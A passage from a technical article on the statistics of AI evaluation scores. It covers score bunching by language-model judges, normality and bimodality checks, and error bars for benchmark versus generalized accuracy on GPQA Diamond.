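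Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues attribute the two peaks to the task, since a command usually either works or doesn't. That is plausible, but some of the low marks the models gave had another cause. Students sometimes used a file name or path they had created in an earlier exercise. The models marked each exercise separately and penalized such answers for not matching the reference solution, even when the answers were consistent with the student's earlier work.

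### Language-model judges use few of the available numbers

Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use a language model to rate each answer, say from 1 to 10. These judges tend to use only a few of the values, though the scale has enough for the ratings to approximate a bell curve.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini judge 2,284 of its own answers to questions from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top mark 78.9% of the time. Some of this is deserved, because the benchmarks include mathematics problems that the model mostly solves. When they changed only the scale, to one running from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common score was 7.0, with 58.5% of the answers. Converted to a share of the range, that is

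$$\frac{7.0-6.2}{7.2-6.2} = 0.80.$$

The judge apparently gave a round number instead of the true maximum, so many answers lost a fifth of their score. An explicit instruction to give the maximum to fully correct or excellent answers helped more on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 than on Arena-Hard, which has open-ended prompts. On MATH-500, the share of answers whose converted score differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than 10 points out of 100 fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

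Social scientists have run into the same problem when they use language models to rate texts. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked several models to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10, which may be partly because these numbers are more common in training text. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent.

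Bunching also produces ties, which make a judge less useful for comparing answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models on pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of the pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both the same score in about 42%.

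Judges differ in where their scores bunch. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared judges of research-level mathematics on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen3-235B's scores were heavily concentrated near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale for the same solutions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested five judges on rating writing for traits such as grammar and cohesion, and they gave few high marks. Human raters put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, but none of the judges put more than 9.3% of its scores at those levels for any trait.

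One remedy is to average all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using only the rating it outputs. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to an 8 and 0.4 to a 7, the item score becomes $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 7 = 7.6$. Girrbach et al. and Licht et al. both found that this usually improves the scores. It smooths the histogram less when the judge puts almost all the probability on one rating, as Llama-3.3-70B often did.

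An evaluator who finds two peaks in a judge's scores therefore can't conclude that the answers themselves fall into two groups. To check, the evaluator would need to read the answers or have a second judge score them.

### Checking ten scores by hand

The usual checks are easiest to follow on a small set. The table below gives invented scores for ten answers, A to J, in proportions similar to those of the exam. The scores have a mean of 0.6 and a median of 0.75, and no answer received either score.

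| Answer | Score | Distance from mean | Normal quantile | Score on the normal line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.6 | −1.64 | −0.16 |
| B | 0 | −0.6 | −1.04 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | −0.6 | −0.67 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.39 | 0.42 |
| E | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.13 | 0.54 |
| F | 1 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| G | 1 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| H | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| I | 1 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| J | 1 | 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.36 |

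**Histogram.** The scores form three bars, with three answers at 0, two at 0.5 and five at 1. When a grader uses only a few values, one bar for each value is better than wide bins. The exam study's top bin doesn't separate an answer that earned 90% from a perfect one. The models had to give marks in steps of 0.05 points, so an exercise worth 0.25 points had only six possible marks.

**Quantile-quantile plot.** This plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal distribution. It pairs the $i$-th lowest of $n$ scores with a normal quantile, the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $(i-0.5)/n$. For answer A, this probability is 0.05 and the quantile is −1.64. If the scores are normal, the plotted points lie close to a straight line whose height at zero is the mean and whose slope is the standard deviation, here 0.6 and 0.46. The last column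 of the table gives the heights on that line. The actual points form three flat steps, and the line's heights at the two ends are −0.16 and 1.36, which are outside the range of possible scores.

**Skewness and kurtosis.** Both summarize the shape in one number. Let $m_k$ be the average of the distances from the mean, each raised to the power $k$. For the ten answers,

$$m_2 = \frac{3(0.36)+2(0.01)+5(0.16)}{10} = 0.19,$$

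$$m_3 = \frac{3(-0.216)+2(-0.001)+5(0.064)}{10} = -0.033,$$

$$m_4 = \frac{3(0.1296)+2(0.0001)+5(0.0256)}{10} = 0.0517.$$

The skewness is $s = m_3/m_2^{3/2} \approx -0.40$. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and a negative value means the low scores lie further from the mean than the high ones. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues call the models' marks "right-skewed" because the taller peak is on the right, but the standard term for such marks is "left-skewed" or "negatively skewed".

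The kurtosis is $k = m_4/m_2^2 \approx 1.43$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a uniform one, in which every value in a range is equally likely, has 1.8. Two separate groups of scores push the kurtosis lower still. The "excess" kurtosis used for BoolQ is the kurtosis minus 3, which here is −1.57.

**Shapiro–Wilk test.** The statistic $W$ compares two ways of measuring the spread of the scores:

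$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted scores. The weights $a_i$ come from the values that sorted normal data would have on average, so the top of the fraction measures the spread as the slope of the quantile-quantile plot does. The bottom is the ordinary sum of squares. The two agree when the data are normal, which makes $W$ close to 1, its maximum.

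For ten scores, published tables give weights of 0.5739, 0.3291, 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399. Each multiplies the gap between a high score and the matching low one, starting with the highest and lowest. The gaps here are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so

$$W = \frac{(0.5739+0.3291+0.2141+0.0612+0.0200)^2}{1.90} \approx 0.76.$$

With ten scores, the test rejects normality at the 5% level if $W$ is below 0.842 and at the 1% level if it is below 0.781. It rejects normality for these answers at both levels.

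**Sarle's bimodality coefficient.** A rejection doesn't reveal what is wrong with the shape. This coefficient is meant to detect two peaks. *Fast nonlinear integration drives accurate encoding of input information*, a study of signals in large systems, uses the version for samples:

$$b = \frac{s^2+1}{(k-3) + \dfrac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}.$$

The last term approaches 3 as $n$ grows, so for large samples $b$ is simply $(s^2+1)/k$. This gives $1/3$ for a normal distribution and $1/1.8 = 5/9$ for a uniform one. For a distribution with only two values, which occur with probabilities $p$ and $q = 1-p$, it gives

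$$s^2+1 = \frac{(q-p)^2}{pq}+1 = \frac{1-3pq}{pq} = k,$$

so the coefficient is exactly 1, whatever $p$ is. Every BoolQ result would score 1, unless the system got everything right or everything wrong. No distribution can score higher.

Analysts usually take a coefficient above $5/9$, about 0.556, as a sign of two peaks. *The Affective Ising Model*, a paper on how people's moods vary, uses this threshold. For the ten answers, the large-sample formula gives $1.159/1.432 \approx 0.81$. Under the same assumptions used to estimate the mean, the binned exam marks have a skewness of about −0.34, a kurtosis of about 1.43 and a coefficient of about 0.78.

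### What the bimodality coefficient gets wrong

With the correction for sample size, the coefficient for the ten answers falls from 0.81 to 0.42, well below the threshold. The same proportions among 1,000 answers would give 0.80. So the corrected coefficient misses the two peaks in the small set, although they are obvious in the histogram.

The opposite error is also easy to produce. Suppose 80 of 100 answers get full marks, 12 get 0.9, five get 0.8 and three get 0.7. This distribution has a single peak at the top and a short tail, as expected on an easy benchmark. Its large-sample coefficient is about 0.83, slightly higher than for the two-peaked set, because strong skewness raises the coefficient, as separate peaks do.

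In real data, the verdict can depend heavily on the method. *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and 'Free Choice' Saccades* examined 180 sets of eye-movement reaction times. The coefficient exceeded the threshold in 45 of them, but a comparison of fitted one-peak and two-peak curves favoured two peaks in 117. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, noted that it was unclear which measure of bimodality should be the gold standard. For benchmark scores, the coefficient seems most useful for quickly picking out which of many histograms to look at.

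### Small samples, large samples and the next test

Normality tests share the weakness that Lumley and colleagues described for medical costs, and the ten answers illustrate it. For five scores with much the same shape (0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1), $W$ is 0.82, and with five scores the test rejects at the 5% level only below 0.762. The data look no more normal than before, but the test does not reject normality. The result also depends on which test is used. The Jarque–Bera statistic, which was over a thousand for BoolQ, is only 1.3 for the ten answers. With the same proportions, it would take about 47 answers for the statistic to exceed 6 and the test to reject.

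With large samples, a test can instead reject normality over departures too small to affect the interval. A distribution with a skewness of 0.1 and normal kurtosis is hard to tell from a bell curve by eye, but the Jarque–Bera test would typically reject it with about 3,600 scores. The average of 3,600 independent scores has a skewness of only $0.1/\sqrt{3600} \approx 0.002$, so an interval based on the normal curve would be fine. Marking in coarse steps, such as 0.05, also causes rejections, because a normal variable is continuous.

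The shape of the distribution of exam marks, like that of BoolQ's zeros and ones, would have little effect on the accuracy of an error bar. If the 1,200 answers were independent, their average would have a skewness of about −0.01. Answers by the same student probably aren't independent, and a normality test does not check for independence.

When scores fail a normality test, people often switch to a method that doesn't assume normality. For example, an evaluator comparing two systems on separate sets of items might use a t-test if the scores pass and the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which uses the scores' ranks, if they fail. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, strongly advises against choosing between the two tests this way.

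He simulated pairs of groups with the same mean and median but standard deviations 10% apart. Each group had 1,000 values, and the data were heavily skewed, with a skewness of 3. Because the means were equal, a test for a difference in means at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of comparisons. The t-test did so in 5.1% of comparisons for gamma-distributed data and 4.9% for lognormal data. The rank test gave a significant result in 99% of comparisons for the gamma data and 28% for the lognormal data.

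The rank test was working correctly, but it tests a different hypothesis, that a random value from one group is equally likely to be above or below a random value from the other. In the gamma case, the probability was 56% rather than 50%, and 1,000 values per group were plenty to detect the difference. Fagerland didn't simulate the two-step procedure, but with data this skewed a normality test would almost always reject normality, so the procedure would have nearly the same error rates as the rank test.

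In small samples the pre-test has a different problem. It passes samples that happen to look normal, but the t-test's 5% error rate was derived for all samples, not just those. It is safer to choose the method in advance, based on which quantity is being compared. If the benchmark score is an average, that quantity is the mean, and the t-test is suitable when there are many independent items. Fagerland adds that when a few outliers dominate, the mean may be a poor summary even though the t-test still works. Such heavy tails matter for the Atari games.

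### Normality is rare among test scores

Educational researchers have checked thousands of people's scores at a time and almost never find a normal distribution. In *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures*, Micceri (1989) examined 440 distributions from large samples of achievement tests and psychological measures. All 440 differed significantly from normal at the 1% level. Their tails ranged from as light as a uniform distribution's to as heavy as a double exponential's, and some distributions were extremely asymmetric or had multiple peaks. Micceri also found strong preferences for certain digits, so bunching at particular numbers is not unique to language models.

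Ho and Yu (2015), in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, collected 504 distributions from American state tests in reading and mathematics, covering more than 31 million results. The smallest had 8,982 pupils and the largest 689,938. They write that rejecting normality is "hardly surprising" at such sizes, so they reported skewness and kurtosis to show how far the distributions departed from normality.

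Much of what they found follows from how tests work. Among the 174 distributions of raw scores, every one had negative skewness, and on every test the average pupil earned more than 55% of the points. A simple model connects the two facts. If a test has $m$ items and each pupil answers each one correctly with the same probability $p$, the skewness of the total is

$$\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}},$$

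which is negative whenever $p$ is above one half. With 50 items and $p = 0.75$ it is about −0.16. Pupils differ in ability and items in difficulty, so Ho and Yu use a more flexible model for the actual scores, but easy tests have negative skewness there too.

Many states convert raw scores to a reporting scale. This conversion brought skewness closer to zero overall and raised kurtosis. Distributions from one state resembled each other across grades and subjects but differed a good deal from those of other states. Ho and Yu attribute much of this to scoring procedures and stress that a non-normal distribution isn't a flaw in itself. They recommend repeating the analysis on scores transformed to a normal shape to see whether the conclusions change.

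Both surveys describe distributions across people, where each number is one person's result on a whole test. Researchers often rightly cite both as a warning against assuming that scores are normally distributed, but the surveys do not show how one person's item scores are distributed.

The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is the distribution of benchmark scores across systems. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, ran Shapiro–Wilk tests on several collections of such scores, correcting for testing many benchmarks at once. The tests rejected normality for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, based on the accuracies of 5,452 language models. They also rejected it for each of 56 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, based on the scores of 263 models.

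The median $W$ was 0.84 for MMLU and 0.89 for MTEB. Normal samples of these sizes would give values very close to 1, so the departures from normality are not so small that only a large sample would reveal them. A third collection covers 118 models, but most of their scores are missing, leaving an average of about 37 models per benchmark. There, the tests rejected normality for only 60 of 114 benchmarks, which Smola attributes to the smaller number of observations.

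### Using a normal model for scores that aren't normal

Smola nevertheless treats the scores as normal in the rest of the work, which aims to save money by running a new model on a few benchmarks and predicting its scores on the others. Smola assumes that a model's scores follow a multivariate normal distribution, so the scores on each benchmark are normal and the relations between benchmarks are linear. Each missing score is predicted as its expected value given the known scores.

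The case of two benchmarks shows why this can work. Rescale both so that their scores have mean 0 and variance 1 across models, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Suppose we predict the score $z_2$ on the second benchmark as a multiple $c$ of the score $z_1$ on the first. The expected squared error is

$$E\left[(z_2 - c\,z_1)^2\right] = 1 - 2cr + c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = r$, where it equals $1-r^2$. The normal model gives the same prediction, $r z_1$. But the calculation uses only the means, the variances and the correlation, so $r z_1$ is the best linear prediction for any distribution that shares them. With a correlation of 0.9, a model one standard deviation above average in college chemistry gets a prediction of 0.9 standard deviations above average in high-school chemistry, and the expected squared error is 0.19.

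Smola calls the normal distribution a "working model" for this reason. The study also judges its predictions by squared error, so normality isn't needed there either. If the scores were normal, no curved rule could beat the straight line, and the model would give the correct probability of a surprisingly low score. Without normality, both claims have to be checked. More flexible predictors did not help when Smola tried them on held-out models: one was not significantly better than the straight line, and another was far worse.

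If item scores fail the normality test that *ECBD* suggests, the consequences again depend on how designers use the average. A failure is a reason not to describe the average as the typical result, or to use a formula that predicts how often a single answer will score below some mark.

### Where to find item scores

Designers can run these checks on their own results, but outsiders need the item scores, and most publications give only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every evaluation already produces item scores and that evaluators routinely discard them after computing the total. The paper introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items from widely used benchmarks.

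Each record links an item to the exact input a model received, the model's settings, its response and one or more scores. To check a benchmark, an evaluator would select one model and one scoring method, collect the scores for all items and plot them in a histogram. If the scores allow partial credit and form two peaks, the evaluator can read the responses in each peak to find out whether the zeros come from wrong answers or from how the answers were marked, as with some of the file names in the Linux exam.

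The archive is less suited to studying how results are distributed across systems. Each dataset has results from between 11 and 252 models, and a normality test on 11 results would detect only the most extreme departures from normality.

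## GPQA Diamond: two accuracies behind one average

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each answer is right or wrong, as in BoolQ, so an evaluator would again learn nothing new from a normality test on the item scores. But the questions differ in difficulty, and one way of computing the benchmark's error bar assumes that these difficulties are normally distributed.

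One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a slight spread in energy, here up to about $7 \times 10^{-7}$ electronvolts. Only one option, $10^{-4}$ electronvolts, is larger than that.

The questions come from GPQA, a benchmark of 448 questions written by experts in the three fields. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts in the same fields got 65% of the 448 right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the Diamond subset consists of questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right.

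GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark appeared, and guessing gives 25%. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking with 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. The top two systems on its final list are 0.25 points apart, equivalent to half a question.

Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open collection of evaluation code, lists runs from December 2025 with one answer per question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% with a standard error of 1.8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% with a standard error of 3.2 points. These standard errors could describe how much the score would change if the system answered the same questions again, or if it answered different questions.

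### One average, two targets

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, a system's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar items. Their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is number 800-3 in a series on trustworthy AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

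Let $x_i$ be the chance that a system answers item $i$ correctly. The system's benchmark accuracy is the average of $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and its generalized accuracy, $\mu$, is the average chance across the whole population of items. The share of correct answers is an unbiased estimate of benchmark accuracy, and also of $\mu$ if the items are drawn at random from the population. As an estimate of $\mu$, it has an additional source of error, because the benchmark may happen to contain unusually easy or hard items.

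### Splitting the variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error by writing each item score as $s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of one particular answer. It averages zero on every item and has variance $\sigma_i^2$. For an item drawn at random,

$$\text{Var}(s) = E\left[(x-\mu+\varepsilon)^2\right] = \text{Var}(x) + 2E\left[(x-\mu)\,\varepsilon\right] + E\left[\varepsilon^2\right].$$

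The middle term is zero, because luck averages zero whatever the value of $x$. This leaves

$$\text{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(x)}_{\text{differences between items}} + \underbrace{E[\sigma_i^2]}_{\text{inconsistency on the same item}}.$$

Suppose the system now answers each item $K$ times and the item score is the mean of those answers. The variance due to luck shrinks by a factor of $K$, but the differences between items remain. The two standard errors are

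$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{nK}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}}.$$

Miller's example is a system whose success rates are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, so that it nearly always fails on some items, nearly always succeeds on others, and is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. The mean of $x$ is $1/2$ and the mean of $x^2$ is $1/3$, so

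$$\text{Var}(x) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad E[\sigma_i^2] = E[x(1-x)] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

With 198 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Collecting more answers to each item can bring the standard error of benchmark accuracy as close to zero as the evaluator wants, but the standard error of generalized accuracy will not fall below 2.1 points unless more items are added.

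A common mistake is to treat ten answers to each of 198 items as 1,980 independent results. The usual formula then gives 1.1 points, half the correct figure for generalized accuracy. The safe procedure is to average the answers to each item first and compute $s/\sqrt{n}$ from the 198 item averages. For benchmark accuracy, if $\hat{x}_i$ is the share of the $K$ answers to item $i$ that are right, the standard error is

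$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\hat{x}_i(1-\hat{x}_i)}{K-1}}.$$

This formula needs at least two answers per item, since a single answer can't show whether a system is consistent. One system might have a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, while another always gets the same half right and misses the rest. With one answer per item, both produce about half ones and half zeros. Across repeated runs, the first system's score would vary with a standard error of 3.6 points, while the second's would not change.

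Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, is a poor substitute for repetition. In the uniform example with yes/no questions, a temperature of zero turns every success rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples $\text{Var}(x)$ to $1/4$, so the standard error for generalized accuracy is 3.6 points again. Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model where possible, which has the same effect as unlimited repetitions.

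### What NIST found about interval widths

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the resulting 95% intervals for GPQA Diamond.

For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ gave much wider intervals than a method that uses repeated answers to measure each model's inconsistency. This is expected from the variance split, because the simple formula includes differences between items, which are irrelevant when the items are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple formula was valid but gave the widest intervals. Using repeated answers narrowed them, and a statistical model of the items' difficulties narrowed them further. All the methods gave similar estimates.

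The choice of error bar matters when evaluators check published scores. Epoch AI, a research group, compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs. It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, and found no significant discrepancy. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% and scored 67.0% in Epoch AI's run.

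Epoch AI's standard errors seem, from their size, to include uncertainty from the choice of questions. But both scores in each pair come from the same questions, so that choice can't explain a gap between them. The error bar for the gap should cover only inconsistency in the two runs. In the uniform example with ten answers per item in each run, it would be 1.3 points, whereas Epoch AI's approach would use 2.2. Epoch AI's conclusion probably still holds, since six of the eight gaps are 1.7 points or less and Vals AI's own run of Maverick gave 69.4%.

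Neither error bar covers differences in how evaluators run a model. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in the Inspect Evals run and 86.6% in the Vals AI run, most likely because it reasoned much less before answering in the Inspect Evals run.

### A model that does assume normality

The method that gave the narrowest intervals is a generalized linear mixed model. Other fields use such models routinely, but AI evaluators seldom do. Like an item response model, it estimates the systems' abilities and the items' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the chance $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ answers item $i$ correctly satisfies

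$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

The left side is the log-odds, which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. On this scale, $\theta_j$ is the system's latent ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the difficulties.

The model is "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random effects. The abilities are fixed effects, which are particular numbers the evaluator wants to know, and the difficulties are random effects, which are draws from a population. The evaluator chooses which effects to treat as fixed and which as random. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) describes a test in which several language models answered the same yes/no questions about 200 research papers. The papers were random effects and the questions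 were fixed effects. This choice suits a conclusion about how the language models would answer those questions for other papers.

Normality is a real assumption in this model, but it applies to the difficulties and not to the item scores, which are still zeros and ones. It enters the result because generalized accuracy is now an average over the assumed bell curve:

$$\text{generalized accuracy of system } j = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b)}}\;\frac{e^{-b^2/2\tau^2}}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\,db.$$

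A system with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of success on an item of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy on items with $\tau = 1.5$ is 67%. The second figure is lower because easy items can raise the chance of success only from 73% to nearly 100%, while hard items can lower it by more.

Assuming that item difficulties are normally distributed can make the accuracy estimate more precise. Suppose $\theta = 4$ and $\tau = 2$, which gives a generalized accuracy of about 93%, and the system has answered so often that its success rate on each of the 198 items is practically known. The plain average of those rates has a standard error of 0.90 points. If the difficulties are normal and $\tau$ is already known precisely from other systems' answers, an evaluator can estimate $\theta$ from the average log-odds and convert it to an accuracy. The standard error is then 0.67 points, about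 a quarter less. The plain average depends heavily on how many very hard items happen to be in the benchmark, whereas the normal model lets the evaluator infer their share from the rest of the difficulty distribution.

The inference about very hard items is also the weak point, because it can be wrong if the log-odds of success don't follow a normal curve. Suppose a system has a 99% success rate on nine-tenths of the items and 5% on the rest, perhaps because their answer keys are wrong. Its true average is 89.6%. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation of log-odds gives 90.9%, and collecting more answers or items would not remove the error. An interval narrowed by the model could then miss the true value more often than it should.

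A quantile-quantile plot of the estimated difficulties is a natural first check of whether item difficulties are normally distributed. However, the estimates can look more normal than the real difficulties because the model pulls uncertain ones towards the centre of the assumed curve. A stricter check is to simulate answers from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. If 22 systems all had $\theta = 1$ and the items had $\tau = 1.5$, the model would predict about one item in 198 that every system misses when each answers once. Ten such items would suggest a separate group of very hard or faulty questions. An evaluator can also refit the model with another distribution of difficulties and see whether the accuracy or its interval changes noticeably.

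Some departures from normality are not serious. The uniform example breaks the assumption because the log-odds of uniformly distributed success rates follow a logistic distribution, but that distribution is also a symmetric bell curve, with somewhat heavier tails than the normal (a kurtosis of 4.2 instead of 3).

### Hard questions and inconsistent answers

The fitted model also estimates how hard each question is. NIST found that chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were harder for the 22 models than those in physics and biology. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" all had about the same median difficulty. The writers may have judged badly, or people and language models may find different questions hard.

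In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" has arguments to judge as logically valid or invalid. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, they were more consistent on the penguin task than on the fallacies task, but their success also varied more from one question to another on the penguin task.

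For right-or-wrong answers these are two sides of one finding. As with BoolQ, the average fixes the total variance, so two tasks with the same average have the same total to divide. If inconsistency takes up more of it, differences between questions must take up less. (The split on the model's log-odds scale need not balance so exactly.)

Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer improves the accuracy of a system that has an 83% chance of answering every question correctly, but not of one that always fails on the same 17% of questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy gains more from repeated answers on the fallacies task and from new questions on the penguin task.

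A model's answers to the same question can vary a lot. In a test described in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered each question of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level benchmark, 100 times. When a question counted as correct only if all 100 answers were right, GPT-4o scored 5 points above random guessing, which was not a significant difference. Its score was 17.7 points higher when only a majority of answers had to be right. Polite and commanding prompts also produced significant differences on many individual questions, but these disappeared in the average.

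### Comparing two systems question by question

The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is to combine their separate standard errors, $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, but this wastes information when both systems have answered the same items. Miller recommends taking the difference on each item, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, and computing the standard error of the average difference as $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$.

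Suppose system A gets 150 of the 198 questions right and system B gets 140, a gap of 5.1 points. Their separate standard errors combine to 4.5 points, so the gap doesn't look significant. The paired standard error depends on how often the systems disagree. If A alone is right on 20 questions and B alone on 10, the paired standard error is 2.7 points and the gap is still not quite significant. With the same two scores, if A alone is right on 12 questions and B alone on 2, it falls to 1.9 points and the gap is significant.

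Pairing works because systems tend to find the same items hard. In terms of the variance split,

$$\text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B).$$

If both systems have uniformly distributed success rates with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is $1/24$. With ten answers per item, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points without pairing and 2.4 with it. (Miller's own worked figures for this case reduce the variance by too little: he goes from $1/6$ to $1/9$ for the success rates alone, where the formula gives $1/12$.)

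A lead can be significant in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For the 198 questions themselves, only inconsistency contributes to the standard error, which is 1.3 points, so a 4-point lead is clearly significant. For generalized accuracy, the same lead is about 1.6 paired standard errors, too few to conclude that A is better on questions of this kind. NIST notes that this can happen with real pairs of models.

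*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two sources of error prediction noise and data noise. It suggests that earlier research mostly ignored prediction noise because few experiments outside computing can measure it directly. A pupil who is asked the same exam question ten times remembers the earlier attempts, whereas a language model can answer each time without any memory of them.

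### Comparing many systems

Vals AI's final list has 138 entries, which makes 9,453 possible pairs. If none of them differed, tests at the 5% level would still find about 470 significant differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to this situation. The score of system $m$ on item $i$ becomes

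$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m},$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the system's advantage over the average system, $\delta_i$ is an effect of the item that all systems share, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is the remaining noise. An analysis of variance first tests whether the systems differ at all. If they do, the evaluator compares pairs with a stricter threshold that allows for the number of comparisons. With only two systems, the first step is equivalent to Miller's paired test.

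In a simulation with four equally good systems and 400 questions, uncorrected tests wrongly found at least one difference 19.2% of the time. The analysis of variance did so 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests and three after correction. Two of these three differences were also significant in a mixed-model analysis. The third, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034 where the threshold was 0.0033, so whether it counts as significant depends on which of two reasonable methods is used.

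The way the mixed model was specified mattered more than this near miss. The first version had a random effect for each subject but not for each question, and its standard error for a difference was 1.57 points, about as large as without pairing. With a random effect for each question, the standard error was 1.30 points. The model is linear and treats the zeros and ones as continuous, so Mandujano Reyes recommends checking it with a rank-based test or a model on the log-odds scale. Here, a rank-based test led to the same conclusion.

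### What if the questions are not a random sample?

Generalized accuracy seems to require a random sample of questions. GPQA Diamond is not one, because its creators chose the questions based on how particular people had answered them. Miller acknowledges the assumption and describes the population of questions behind a benchmark as hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

Benchmark accuracy avoids the objection because only the system's answers vary by chance. It is enough to show whether a new version of a model does better on these 198 questions, but few people care about the questions for their own sake.

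It is more useful to define the population by the process that produced the questions. Generalized accuracy is then the expected score on questions that similar experts would write under the same instructions and that would pass the same filter. This population is narrower than "graduate-level science", but it is well defined. The error bar still assumes that the questions are independent, so it would need adjusting for clusters if, say, one writer had contributed many similar questions.

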